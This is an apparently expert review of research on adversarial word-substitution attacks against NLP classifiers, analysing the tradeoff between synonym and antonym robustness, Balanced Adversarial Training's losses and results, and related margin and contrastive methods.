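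SAFER raised the antonym rate in all six comparisons. It also raised the rate on MNLI texts from genres that were not in the training data, from 58.6% to 65.1% for BERT and from 57.7% to 69.5% for RoBERTa. This increase was hard to detect from accuracy on unedited texts, which improved during SAFER training and ended within two points of the accuracy from normal training on every dataset.

The antonym rate did not rise most where the synonym rate fell most. On SNLI, SAFER cut the synonym rate by 23 points and raised the antonym rate by only 2. On MRPC, it cut the synonym rate by 5 points and raised the antonym rate by 9, although the MRPC results varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 4.3 points after SAFER training). If sensitivity always fell in proportion to the gain in stability, SNLI should have had one of the largest increases in the antonym rate.

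The experiment also lacks a control for the length of training. Chen and colleagues don't report how many epochs of normal training their comparison models had, but they trained the models for their own method for only two or three. If the normally trained models had equally few, some of the increase could come from training several times as long rather than from the synonym swaps. Training a comparison model normally for fifteen epochs would have shown whether it did.

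Chen and colleagues also compared batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 on MNLI and QQP. Batch size is the number of texts the network processes before each parameter update. Smaller batches made the synonym attack less successful and the antonym attack more successful, and reduced accuracy on unedited texts.

Chen and colleagues think that small batches may make the model overfit to the fickle examples. Overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training texts and worse on new ones, but these classifiers also resisted synonym swaps in new texts, so any overfitting was to the kind of edit rather than to the training texts. The explanation may simply be that small batches gave the network more SAFER training, since an epoch with batches of 8 has four times as many updates as one with batches of 32. In either case, the experiment supports the link between the two rates but doesn't explain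 it.

### Which study came first

Wang and colleagues published this pattern more than a year before Chen and colleagues did, and wrote that adversarial training and label-changing examples "seem to constitute a natural contradiction". Chen and colleagues don't cite them in their 2022 paper, and describe their own work as the first to study the tradeoff in natural language processing.

The claim to be first is defensible only in a narrower form. Wang and colleagues reported the tradeoff in a short pilot experiment to motivate their own training method. Chen and colleagues made it their main subject, searched for new failures in each trained classifier and tracked the rates of both kinds of failure during training. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* credits only the 2022 paper and doesn't mention the tests in which the tradeoff was weak or absent.

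### Tests without a clear tradeoff

A2T made classifiers less fickle without consistently making them more obstinate. On MNLI, the antonym rate fell by one point for BERT and rose by one point for RoBERTa. On QQP, it rose by two points for RoBERTa but fell by almost nine for BERT, which therefore improved on both attacks.

The A2T results apparently come from a single run each, so differences of one or two points may be noise. A nine-point difference would be large, since the antonym rate for normally trained BERT on QQP had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across three runs. Chen and colleagues write that classifiers trained with A2T and SAFER are "more vulnerable to obstinate adversarial examples". This is true of A2T when compared with their own balanced method, but it isn't true for BERT on either dataset when compared with normal training.

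They don't discuss why the two methods differ. One possible reason is that A2T is much milder. SAFER can replace any word in any text at every step, whereas A2T adds a limited number of edited texts and keeps training on the originals, from which the classifier can still learn which words matter. A2T also reduced the synonym rate by only about half as much as SAFER did. But milder training of the same kind should still raise the antonym rate, just by less, and A2T lowered it by nine points. A2T also checks that the whole edited text stays similar to the original, which may remove some harmful swaps.

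The other exception is on MNLI, where Chen and colleagues found no significant tradeoff with their negation attack. On QQP, SAFER training made classifiers more obstinate under the same attack.

This is some evidence against the idea that SAFER simply makes a network less sensitive to small changes, because such a network should also start to overlook negations on MNLI. The MNLI training data may have prevented that. People often contradict a given sentence by adding "not" or "never", so a classifier can already learn from the unedited examples that negation matters. SAFER swaps words for similar ones and doesn't insert or delete negations, so a classifier trained with it should still learn most of this. The pattern is probably less clear in duplicate questions. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

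### What could cause the increase

Chen and colleagues attribute the tradeoff to distance-oracle misalignment, meaning that some label-changing edits are nearer to the original than some label-preserving ones. Their evidence is a set of t-SNE plots of RoBERTa's representations of 500 MNLI examples and their edited versions. t-SNE reduces high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours close together.

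Both kinds of edited text were close to the originals after normal training and after SAFER training. The plots are therefore consistent with misalignment, which may help explain why the antonym attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs even after normal training. But they show no obvious change that would explain the rise from 56% to 67%. t-SNE also distorts distances, and Chen and colleagues don't report the distances themselves.

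Errors in the synonym lists could also be responsible. Chen and colleagues write on their project page that they expected a tradeoff in text because synonym swaps don't always preserve the correct label.

The most obvious error would be an antonym on a synonym list, which is more likely if Chen and colleagues used unadjusted GloVe vectors. They write that their synonyms came from GloVe, but also that they followed Ye and colleagues, who used counter-fitted GloVe vectors and often called them simply GloVe. Chen and colleagues may have done the same, in which case their lists probably contained very few antonyms. Chiang and Lee found that the average number of antonyms among the 30 nearest neighbours of words in counter-fitted GloVe was zero to two decimal places.

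Other words can change the label just as effectively. Most of those 30 neighbours were unrelated words, and even a similarity above Chen and colleagues' minimum of 0.8 doesn't guarantee the same meaning. Mrkšić and colleagues list pairs that were far too similar in their starting vectors. Counter-fitting corrected "north" and "south" but not "bride" and "groom" or "breakfast" and "dinner". Their test used different vectors from SAFER's, so these pairs may not be on SAFER's lists. But pairs like these can be a danger in natural language inference, since "They are eating dinner" contradicts "They are eating breakfast" although neither word is the other's antonym.

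*NatLogAttack* (2023) describes the same problem in attacks on inference models. Its attack uses natural logic, a set of rules for how replacing a word with a more general, more specific or opposite one affects what follows from a sentence. By comparison, attacks that choose replacements by word vectors or language models often produced words related to the original that broke the logical relation between the two sentences. The paper also gives six examples in which edits made by these rules changed the correct label but RoBERTa kept its old answer, so obstinacy is not limited to WordNet antonyms.

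Hauser and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a classifier can learn to ignore changes of meaning without becoming less accurate. They trained BERT on random word swaps, favouring the less similar words. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp reviews, while accuracy on unedited texts changed by less than half a point. Yet people had judged that only about a quarter of TextFooler's swaps preserved the meaning, so the trained classifier was probably ignoring many real changes. That may be harmless for identifying a news story's topic, but it is much riskier for deciding whether two sentences mean the same.

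Faulty lists can't be the whole explanation, because FreeLB doesn't use lists and still lowered accuracy on the contrast sets. But its drops were at most 2.1 points, so faulty lists could explain much of SAFER's larger effect.

Part of the increase may not be a failure. "A woman is sleeping" contradicts the premise about the guitarist, just as "A man is sleeping" does. A classifier that learns this has improved, but the antonym attack counts its answer as obstinate. This could inflate the increases on MNLI and SNLI, where many contradictions are still contradictions after an antonym swap. It explains the increase on QQP less convincingly, because replacing a word with its opposite in one of two duplicate questions usually changes that question's meaning.

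The human-written contrast sets largely avoid this problem, and they show only a small tradeoff. On SNLI, the only dataset in both studies, BERT's accuracy on the contrast set fell by 1.6 points with FreeLB, and its antonym rate rose by 2.2 points with SAFER. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the studies used different measures and training methods. But no study using labels checked by people has shown an increase as large as RoBERTa's 11 points on MNLI.

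Training SAFER on swaps that people had checked would help show how much of the increase comes from faulty lists, and testing the resulting classifiers on contrast sets would help show how much comes from mislabelled antonym edits.

### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated either study on a large language model. The closest result comes from *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies a model that answers yes/no questions about medical images. The researchers first trained it only to answer consistently when a question was reworded. It learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to chance.

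Their solution was to add the ordinary loss for correct answers. If $p$ is the model's probability distribution over "yes" and "no" for the original question and $p'$ its distribution for the paraphrase, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) \big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}} .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much correct answers matter relative to consistent ones.

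SAFER, A2T and FreeLB all train on correct labels, which is a safeguard against the kind of collapse seen in the medical result, where consistency was rewarded without it. The accuracy term penalizes a constant answer, but it doesn't directly compare a question with a slightly edited version that has the opposite answer. A model could therefore still learn to ignore a word that rarely decides the answer in its training data.

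*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies a similar idea to guard models, which are classifiers that check whether messages to or from a chatbot are safe. The method trains the guard model to move its scores for a set of paraphrases towards a shared target. The researchers report more consistent scores, and also tested styles absent from the training data, such as requests containing the word "matey". But this training is one-sided too, so it can't teach the model which small edits make a safe request harmful.

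## Balanced Adversarial Training

Chen and colleagues designed Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT) to give a classifier the signal that one-sided training lacks. It trains the network to represent a text similarly to a version with synonyms swapped in, and differently from a version with an antonym swapped in. BAT therefore tries to change the distances between texts, which the radius argument takes as given.

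Balanced adversarial training (BAT) adapts contrastive learning, which teaches a network to place similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Usually, the similar pair is an example and an altered copy of it, such as a rotated image, and the dissimilar pair is two unrelated examples. Unrelated texts are easy to tell apart, so they teach a network little about small edits. BAT's dissimilar pair is instead a text and its antonym version, which may differ by a single word.

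### One training step

For each labelled text, BAT works as follows.

1. It makes a synonym version by randomly replacing words with others from their synonym lists.
2. It makes an antonym version with a word from WordNet's antonyms.
3. It runs the network on the original and both edited versions to get a representation of each.
4. It computes the ordinary loss, using the original text and its correct label.
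5. It computes a contrastive loss, which is large if the synonym version is far from the original or the antonym version is close to it. If it can't find a valid edit of one kind, it sets that part of the loss to zero.
6. It adds the two losses and updates the network's parameters.

Chen and colleagues designed BAT not to check whether an edit fools the classifier, because this takes less computation than searching for successful attacks. Each text goes through the network three times, whereas A2T may have to try many replacements before it finds one that works. The drawback is that BAT also adjusts the representations of many edited texts that the classifier already labels correctly, and which are therefore not adversarial examples.

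Training took two or three epochs with batches of 32 texts. It produces an ordinary classifier that labels a new text in a single run, without SAFER's vote. The classifier has no certificate of robustness, so the only evidence that it is robust comes from attacks.

### The pairwise loss

Chen and colleagues tried two contrastive losses. Let $x$ be the original text, $y$ its correct label, $\tilde{x}_f$ the synonym version and $\tilde{x}_o$ the antonym version. Let $F_y(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and $d$ the distance between the representations of two texts. The pairwise variant minimises

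$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}} = -\log F_y(x) + \alpha\, d(x, \tilde{x}_f) + \beta \max\big(0,\; m - d(x, \tilde{x}_o)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second pulls the synonym version towards the original, with a weight of $\alpha$. The third pushes the antonym version away, with a weight of $\beta$, until its distance from the original reaches the margin $m$. Beyond the margin this term is zero, so separating the two texts further does not reduce the loss.

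Anyone implementing the method from the paper has to correct two slips. The printed formula has no minus sign before the logarithm, so minimising it would make the correct label less likely. The paper also gives cosine similarity as the distance measure, but similarity is highest when two vectors point the same way. Using it directly would therefore push synonyms apart and pull antonyms together. The distance is presumably one minus the cosine similarity.

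### The triplet loss

The triplet variant compares the two distances with each other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = -\log F_y(x) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, \tilde{x}_f) + m - d(x, \tilde{x}_o)\big).$$

$\lambda$ weights the whole contrastive term, which is zero when the antonym version is at least $m$ farther from the original than the synonym version is. Unlike the pairwise loss, this term has no separate target for either distance.

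The earlier question "What is the main difference between analog and digital signals?" is paired with "How do analog and digital signals differ?" The synonym version replaces "main" with "principal", and the antonym version replaces "difference" with "similarity". Suppose that before training the synonym version is at distance 0.2 from the original and the antonym version is at 0.1, so the antonym version is wrongly closer. After training, the distances are 0.05 and 0.9. The table shows the contrastive part of each loss for these invented distances, with $m = 1$, $\alpha = 1.0$, $\beta = 1.2$ and $\lambda = 1$.

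| | Synonym distance | Antonym distance | Pairwise | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.1 | $0.2 + 1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.28$ | $0.2 + 1 - 0.1 = 1.1$ |
| After training | 0.05 | 0.9 | $0.05 + 1.2 \times 0.1 = 0.17$ | $0.05 + 1 - 0.9 = 0.15$ |

With a margin of 1, which Chen and colleagues used, the two losses are nearly the same thing. They treat the distance as ranging from 0 to 1. In that range $m - d(x, \tilde{x}_o)$ can't be negative, and neither can $d(x, \tilde{x}_f) + m - d(x, \tilde{x}_o)$, so both maximums can be dropped. The contrastive parts become

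$$\alpha\, d(x, \tilde{x}_f) + \beta\,\big(1 - d(x, \tilde{x}_o)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\, d(x, \tilde{x}_f) + \lambda\,\big(1 - d(x, \tilde{x}_o)\big).$$

The triplet loss is then the pairwise loss with $\alpha = \beta = \lambda$. In principle, cosine similarity can be negative, which would allow distances of up to 2. The losses would then differ slightly, because the pairwise loss stops pushing the antonym version away at a distance of 1, while the triplet loss continues until that distance exceeds the synonym version's by 1.

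The pairwise and triplet losses differ more with a smaller margin. At $m = 0.3$, the distances after training give a pairwise loss of 0.05. The antonym version is beyond the margin and adds nothing to this loss, but the loss still pulls the synonym version closer. The triplet loss is zero, so it no longer moves either version.

If a text has no valid antonym version, both losses reduce to the term that pulls the synonym version toward the original, so BAT's training on that text is one-sided. This could apply to much of the data, since the antonym attack leaves out neutral pairs in MNLI and non-duplicate pairs in QQP. It is unclear from the paper whether training also leaves them out.

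### What the contrastive loss does not control

The loss has no term for the correct label of the antonym version. It trains the network to move that version away from the original, but not towards texts that have the new label.

A classifier can make both fickle and obstinate errors even when both contrastive losses are zero. Suppose representations have only two coordinates, and the final layer outputs "duplicate" whenever their sum is above 0.5. The original is at $(1, 0)$, so the output is "duplicate". If the antonym version is at $(0, 1)$, the two vectors are at right angles and their distance is 1, so the antonym loss is zero. But the coordinates still add up to 1, so the output is still "duplicate", which is an obstinate error. If the synonym version is at $(0.3, 0)$, it points in the same direction as the original and their distance is 0, so the synonym loss is also zero. But the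 coordinates add up to only 0.3, so the output is "not duplicate", which is a fickle error.

Real networks have hundreds of coordinates, and the ordinary loss also arranges texts by label, so a large shift in representation will often change the output. But the connection between distance and label is indirect, which may be one reason BAT leaves many obstinate errors.

Cosine distance also pushes representations apart most weakly when they are close together, which is when the push is most needed. If $\theta$ is the angle between two representations, the distance is $1 - \cos\theta$ and its slope is $\sin\theta$, which is about 0.44 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.99 at a distance of 0.9. An antonym version that is still close to the original therefore gets less than half the push of one that is already far away.

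### Results

The table compares BAT with normal training, A2T and SAFER. "Antonym" and "synonym" are the success rates of the two attacks, so lower is better. All numbers are percentages.

| Model and training | MNLI accuracy | MNLI antonym | MNLI synonym | QQP accuracy | QQP antonym | QQP synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 84.0 | 57.5 | 36.6 | 90.8 | 44.9 | 21.2 |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4 | 56.5 | 21.7 | 90.7 | 36.3 | 14.7 |
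| BERT, SAFER | 83.8 | 63.3 | 10.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 4.8 |
| BERT, BAT pairwise | 84.0 | 35.5 | 26.7 | 90.3 | 22.5 | 16.0 |
| BERT, BAT triplet | 84.7 | 34.3 | 25.7 | 90.8 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| RoBERTa, normal | 87.7 | 55.9 | 30.9 | 91.2 | 40.5 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0 | 56.8 | 19.8 | 91.1 | 42.4 | 13.0 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2 | 67.2 | 10.0 | 91.3 | 46.1 | 4.9 |
| RoBERTa, BAT pairwise | 87.2 | 38.7 | 27.3 | 90.2 | 15.3 | 16.6 |
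| RoBERTa, BAT triplet | 87.4 | 33.0 | 27.5 | 91.0 | 13.0 | 16.9 |

Compared with normal training, balanced adversarial training lowered the success rates of both the antonym and synonym attacks in every case. For BERT on MNLI, the triplet variant cut the antonym attack's success rate from 57.5% to 34.3% and the synonym attack's from 36.6% to 25.7%, without reducing accuracy on unedited texts.

Chen and colleagues also tested BERT on two other datasets. On SNLI, the triplet variant reduced the antonym rate from 69.9% to 44.2% and the synonym rate from 27.5% to 15.5%. On MRPC, the antonym rate fell from 67.8% to 45.2%, but the synonym rate was already low and fell only from 8.2% to 6.6%. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the triplet variant lowered the antonym rate by 23 to 29 points and the synonym rate by 2 to 12 points, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points. The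 pairwise variant reduced accuracy slightly more, and RoBERTa lost a full point with it on QQP.

The improvement in obstinacy is far larger than the variation between runs, which was at most about 4 points. Most results are averages over three runs, but the A2T results and the triplet result for RoBERTa on QQP probably come from single runs.

The gains also carried over to MNLI genres that were not in the training data. There, the triplet variant reduced BERT's antonym rate from 58.6% to 34.6% and its synonym rate from 41.2% to 29.0%. It reduced RoBERTa's antonym rate from 57.7% to 33.6% and its synonym rate from 34.6% to 30.2%.

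Chen and colleagues conclude that the triplet variant is better than the pairwise one against antonyms. The advantage is clear for BERT on QQP and SNLI and for RoBERTa on MNLI. For BERT on MNLI the difference is about one point, which is within the variation between runs, and on MRPC the pairwise variant did slightly better. Since the two losses have almost the same form at a margin of 1, the choice of weights could account for much of the difference. Chen and colleagues give the best pairwise weights for BERT on MNLI, but they don't state which value of $\lambda$ they used for the main results.

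### The price in fickleness

BAT is clearly worse than SAFER against synonym attacks. For BERT on MNLI, SAFER's synonym rate was less than half that of BAT's triplet variant. A2T, a milder method, also beat both BAT variants on synonyms in all four comparisons in the table. BAT is therefore a poor choice for someone who only cares about fickleness.

One likely reason is that SAFER applies the ordinary loss to reworded texts, so it penalises the network for mislabelling them. BAT's published formula applies the ordinary loss only to the original text. The synonym version affects training only through its distance from the original, which does not fully determine its label.

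SAFER's much longer training could also explain part of its advantage against synonyms, and part of BAT's advantage against antonyms.

Whether BAT's balance is better depends on how one weighs the two failures. A rough way to combine them is to estimate the share of inputs that at least one of the attacks can break, which lies between the larger of the two rates and their sum. For BERT on MNLI, this range is 34% to 60% with BAT's triplet variant, 63% to 74% with SAFER and 57% to 78% with A2T. BAT therefore does better than SAFER however much each model's failures overlap. It very probably does better than A2T too, but this isn't certain because their ranges overlap slightly.

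This calculation assumes that both rates apply to the same inputs, but the antonym attack leaves out neutral pairs, and Chen and colleagues don't report a synonym rate for just the remaining pairs. The assumption would be riskier on QQP, where the antonym attack covers only duplicate pairs. Rewording one of two duplicate questions makes them look less alike, so a synonym attack may well succeed more often on duplicates than on other pairs.

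### Weights, margin and batch size

Chen and colleagues varied the settings for BERT on MNLI. In the pairwise variant, they kept one weight fixed and raised the other from 1.0 to 2.5. Putting more weight on pulling synonyms closer made the antonym attack more successful, and putting more weight on pushing antonyms away made the synonym attack slightly more successful. The best combination was $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 1.2$.

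Balanced adversarial training (BAT) makes a classifier more robust to both attacks than normal training does, but further gains against one attack still reduce its robustness to the other. Pushing antonyms away seems to cause less of this loss than pulling synonyms closer. This fits the pattern in one-sided training, where pulling alone can increase obstinacy.

The experiment didn't include a weight of zero for either term. Training with only the pull would have shown whether it makes a classifier more obstinate, as SAFER does, and training with only the push would have shown whether it makes a classifier more fickle. Without these tests, we don't know how much each term contributes to the results.

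In the triplet variant, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 3.0 reduced accuracy on unedited texts. One would expect this if the contrastive loss starts to compete with the ordinary loss. For example, an antonym swap doesn't always change a text's correct label, so the contrastive loss may push apart two texts with the same label.

Both attacks became less successful as the margin rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and the effect was larger for the triplet variant. The formulas suggest that the difference arises because, with a small margin, the triplet loss stops acting once the gap between the two distances reaches that margin, while the pairwise loss still pulls synonyms closer. The best margin was 1.0, the largest tested. A larger margin might have worked better still if some distances exceed 1, but otherwise it would only add a constant to the loss.

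Batch size hardly mattered for the triplet variant of BAT. With batches of 8, 16 and 32, the synonym rate stayed between 25.7% and 25.9%, and the antonym rate was 34.6%, 31.1% and 32.2% respectively, which is within the usual variation between runs. In SAFER training, smaller batches widened the gap between the two rates, possibly because they mean more updates. Extra updates don't seem to shift the balance in BAT, where each update can include both kinds of edit.

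Chen and colleagues report their main results on the datasets' validation sets, and seem to have chosen the settings using the same kind of data. This can make a method look better than it is, because some of the settings may suit those texts by chance. The effect is probably small, since the antonym rates for BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI's unfamiliar genres were within a point of the main results.

### The plots of the representations

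To see whether BAT had changed the distances as intended, Chen and colleagues extended the t-SNE plots described earlier to RoBERTa models trained with each of its two variants. The synonym versions were still close to the originals, but the antonym versions had moved away from both, which they had not done after normal training or SAFER.

The paper concludes that BAT "is able to fix the distance-oracle misalignment". Chen and colleagues' project page uses the weaker word "mitigate", which fits the evidence better. The plots show that the effect of the contrastive loss carried over to texts the network hadn't trained on. But the antonym versions in the plots came from the same kind of swap as those in training, so the plots don't show that distances now follow correct labels in general. Other edits, such as replacing "breakfast" with "dinner", can also change the label, and in that case BAT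 has no antonym to learn from.

The attack results also show that balanced adversarial training is not a complete fix. If every antonym version were far from the original and on the correct side of the classifier's decision boundary, the antonym attack would succeed only where the correct label hadn't changed. It still succeeded on about a third of the MNLI inputs. Some of those successes are probably mislabelled, but nobody has checked how many.

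### Do the lower antonym rates reflect better judgement?

BAT trains on words from the lists that the attacks later use. The test texts are new, but a swap such as "difference" for "similarity" may have occurred many times in training. A network could learn the listed pairs one by one without becoming better at noticing other changes of meaning. The results on unfamiliar genres don't rule this out, because those tests used the same lists.

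Chen and colleagues built a negation attack and ran it on classifiers trained with SAFER, but they report no results for it on classifiers trained with BAT. BAT never trains on negation, so the attack would have been an easy way to partly check whether the benefit extends to a different kind of label-changing edit. They could also have used the human-written contrast set for SNLI, on which Wang and colleagues had tested FreeLB a year earlier.

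On QQP, much of the improvement might come from a simple rule of answering "not duplicate" whenever one question contains an antonym of a word in the other. A classifier using this rule could resist many antonym attacks, which take two questions with the same meaning and replace a word in one of them with its opposite. The rule is usually right, but it fails on a pair such as "Is it safe to leave a charger plugged in?" and "Is it dangerous to leave a charger plugged in?", where an answer to one question also answers the other. Neither attack would expose this error, because the synonym attack doesn't introduce antonyms and every change to "not duplicate" counts as correct under the antonym attack.

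On datasets with three labels, the antonym rate also falls when the classifier switches to the wrong new label, such as "neutral" when a swap has turned an entailment into a contradiction. BAT's loss allows this error because it pushes the altered input away from the original but not toward any particular label. The error can't occur on QQP, which has only two labels. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the classifier gave the correct new label on the three-label datasets.

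BAT also pushes apart pairs whose correct label stays the same after the antonym swap, such as the hypotheses about the sleeping man and the sleeping woman. Training could therefore make the classifier fickle in a new way, by teaching it to change its answer after such swaps. The synonym attack wouldn't detect this, and accuracy on unedited texts probably wouldn't either, since measuring it doesn't involve comparing a text with its edited version.

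Reporting the MNLI results separately for entailments and contradictions would help. A lower rate on entailments would usually be an improvement, but a large drop on contradictions could mean the classifier has become worse. Having people label a few hundred of the edited pairs would be even better, because it would directly show whether BAT increases the share of correct answers.

The QQP results are easier to trust than the MNLI ones because QQP has only two labels and the antonym swaps are more likely to change the correct label. The fall in BERT's antonym rate on QQP, from 44.9% to 16.2%, is also the largest in percentage points. But even on QQP, it remains unclear whether the network learned about meaning or about WordNet's antonym pairs.

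### Limitations that the paper acknowledges

Chen and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. They tested only a few ways of constructing adversarial examples, so the tradeoff may not hold for every kind of attack. Their automatic antonym attack works mainly for tasks with pairs of sentences. BAT is also less resistant to synonym attacks than methods that train only against fickleness, though it is more resistant to antonym attacks. They say their goal is to improve the tradeoff, not eliminate it.

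The second limitation rules out many practical uses. Spam filters and comment moderation work on single texts, and replacing a word with its antonym often doesn't change a single text's correct label. Toxicity detection could have been a useful test, since adding or removing toxic words changes the label of a single comment. Chen and colleagues dropped this task because attacks on it succeeded almost every time. That was a sensible reason to leave it out of the tradeoff study, but they should still have tested BAT on it, since BAT would have had the most room for improvement there.

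BAT also needs a reliable source of label-changing edits. For a topic classifier, no dictionary lists the words that turn a sports story into a business story. A developer could write such edits by hand or generate them with a language model, and the contrastive loss would work the same way. But the developer would then often know the new label, and could train on it directly instead of only pushing the edited text's representation away from the original's.

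### Later work

Chen and colleagues released their code, but no later study appears to have retested BAT with other attacks or larger models. Researchers have used the definitions and the tradeoff more than the method. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, for instance, uses the definition of obstinate examples to argue for testing models beyond edits that preserve meaning and adds attacks that turn a text into nonsense without changing the model's output.

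The most direct follow-up is *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023), which argues that antonym attacks find only some obstinate examples. Its attack, GradObstinate, can replace a word with anything in the model's vocabulary. It first picks the word that contributes most to the model's output. It then represents that word as a vector with one position for each vocabulary entry, adds random noise, and uses gradients to adjust the noise until the model's output matches the original. The entry with the highest value becomes the replacement. Finally, the attack discards known synonyms and any edited text that GPT-2, an early language model, rates as similar in meaning to the original.

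This attack succeeded far more often than antonym swaps on all five datasets. Many of its replacements also worked in other sentences and against other models. But the edits are often nonsense. In one example, "The women are doing yoga" becomes "The women are doing burg". The correct label for that hypothesis is unclear, so a model that keeps its old answer may not be wrong. GPT-2 is also a weak tool for judging meaning, and the paper reports no human check of the labels. The high success rates are therefore better evidence of how little these models react to odd words than of how often they miss a real change of meaning.

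An attack's success rate can also depend heavily on its details. The study's antonym attack almost never succeeded on MRPC, whereas the one Chen and colleagues used succeeded on about two thirds of the inputs after normal training. The two studies attacked different models, but the difference in how they searched for words to replace probably matters more. The 2023 attack targeted only the most important word in the first sentence, which may have no antonym, while the 2022 attack could move on to other words.

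BAT has no obvious protection against such replacements, because it trains only on antonyms. The 2023 paper doesn't test whether BAT resists them, and it leaves adversarial training on its examples to future work.

*Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to fact-checking. It trains a classifier to judge whether a document supports a claim, aligning the representations of paraphrases and contrasting them with "hard negatives", which are similar examples with the opposite label. According to the paper, a paraphrase has to preserve the relation between the claim and the document, since changing a name, quantity, date or negation can alter the label.

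The two methods differ mainly in how they choose their negatives. BAT pushes away every antonym version it makes, whether or not the label has changed. The 2026 method treats the most similar opposite-label pairs as possibly ambiguous or mislabelled. It uses the typical similarity between paraphrases to filter out unsafe candidates, and mixes the remaining hard negatives with a broader selection. A filter like this could remove some of BAT's mislabelled pairs, but it could also remove valuable ones, because a classifier is likely to be obstinate on antonym versions that are very similar to the original. Similarity alone can't separate the two cases, so a filter would also need an independent check of the label.

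## Pushing opposite meanings apart with margin and contrastive losses

BAT trains a network to represent a sentence differently when a word is replaced by its antonym, but never gives the edited sentence a new label. Two older methods also teach a model that an edit matters without supplying the correct new output. In 2018, Niu and Bansal trained dialogue systems to assign a lower probability to their original reply after an edit that should change it. In 2021, Wang and colleagues built CLINE, which separates the representations of opposite meanings before the model learns a specific task.

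### A margin on the old reply

Niu and Bansal's main model, VHRED, generates the next reply in a technical-support chat. For edits that should not change the reply, such as paraphrases, they continued training the model on edited messages paired with the original human replies. They used the ordinary loss, which raises the probability of each reply given its message.

The same recipe would do harm when the edit should change the reply. Pairing "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" with a reply to "You need to install Ubuntu" would train the model to make an obstinate error. Niu and Bansal had no correct reply to use instead, because nobody had answered the edited messages. They therefore added a max-margin loss, which only requires the old reply to become less likely. If $s_i$ is an original message, $a_i$ its edited version and $t_i$ the human reply, training minimises

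$$-\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid s_i) + \alpha \sum_i \max\big(0,\; M + \log P(t_i \mid a_i) - \log P(t_i \mid s_i)\big).$$

The printed formula leaves out the first minus sign. The second sum is zero once every reply is sufficiently more likely after the original message than after the edited one. They set $\alpha = 1$ and $M = 0.1$, so each reply has to be at least about 1.1 times as likely after the original, since $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$.

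This loss worked when they trained a model from scratch, which took days, but not when they started with a well-trained model. Such a model usually already assigns the human reply a higher probability after the original message than after the edited one, so the loss has little to correct. They therefore replaced $t_i$ in the margin term with the model's own current reply to the original message. The loss then acts directly on obstinacy, because it penalises the model if that reply remains nearly as likely after the edit.

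The table gives VHRED's scores for matching the technical verbs in the original human reply. After a negation or antonym edit, a lower score is better. The model that was not trained to handle edits scored 5.94 on unedited messages.

| Edit used in training | Edited messages, before | Edited messages, after | Unedited messages, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by replacing words and phrases | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
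| Paraphrase by a neural network | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Added negation | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Antonym | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |
| All five should-not-change edits together | – | – | 6.74 |

Training on paraphrases made the model less fickle and also improved its replies to unedited messages. The margin loss made it more responsive to negation and antonyms without lowering its score on unedited messages, so the lower scores after edits were not due to a general decline. But a lower score after an edit shows only that the reply changed. In one example, the edit turned advice to reinstall startup software into advice not to reinstall it. The original model gave the same reply to both messages. After training, it answered the edited message with a sentence that contained "I don't know how to do that" twice.

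Niu and Bansal never trained one model on both should-change and should-not-change edits. Their combined run used only the five should-not-change edits, and they tested each of the other models only on unedited messages and the type of edit it was trained on. They therefore didn't measure whether training on paraphrases makes a model overlook negation, or whether training on negation makes it react to harmless paraphrases.

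They ran a control in which unrelated messages replaced the edited ones in the margin loss. This had no significant effect on the model's performance. One likely reason is that unrelated messages are too easy to tell apart. In another dialogue task, Niu and Bansal decided against using the margin loss for messages made of random words, because the old reply would be so unlikely that training would hardly change the model.

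### The same margin in a classifier

Making the old label unlikely enough causes a two-label classifier to choose the other label, which is correct if the edit changed the true label. With three labels, the classifier can still switch to the wrong one. A dialogue system can avoid its old reply in many ways, most of them unhelpful.

The margin would have to be much larger than 0.1 to guarantee that the output changes. If a classifier gives "duplicate" a probability of 99% for a pair of questions, the margin loss is already zero when an antonym swap lowers that probability to 89%, and the output is still "duplicate". In a task with $K$ labels, the old label can't be the most probable one if its probability falls below $1/K$. A margin above $\log K$, about 0.69 for two labels and 1.10 for three, guarantees this.

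With such a margin, a loss of zero rules out an obstinate error on that training example. Chen and colleagues' pairwise and triplet losses do not guarantee this, because they act on the distance between representations and not on the output. Niu and Bansal's loss would therefore be an obvious alternative to test in a classifier, though their results come only from reply generators.

### How CLINE works

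CLINE continues pre-training RoBERTa on unlabeled books and Wikipedia articles, and users then fine-tune the model on their own task. One advantage of using antonym swaps in pre-training is that they change a text's meaning more reliably than its label. "The man is famous" and "The man is unknown" mean different things, even if both are labeled neutral when paired with a photo caption. Pre-training can reasonably push them apart, and fine-tuning can still teach the classifier to give them the same label.

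For each text, CLINE makes two edited versions:

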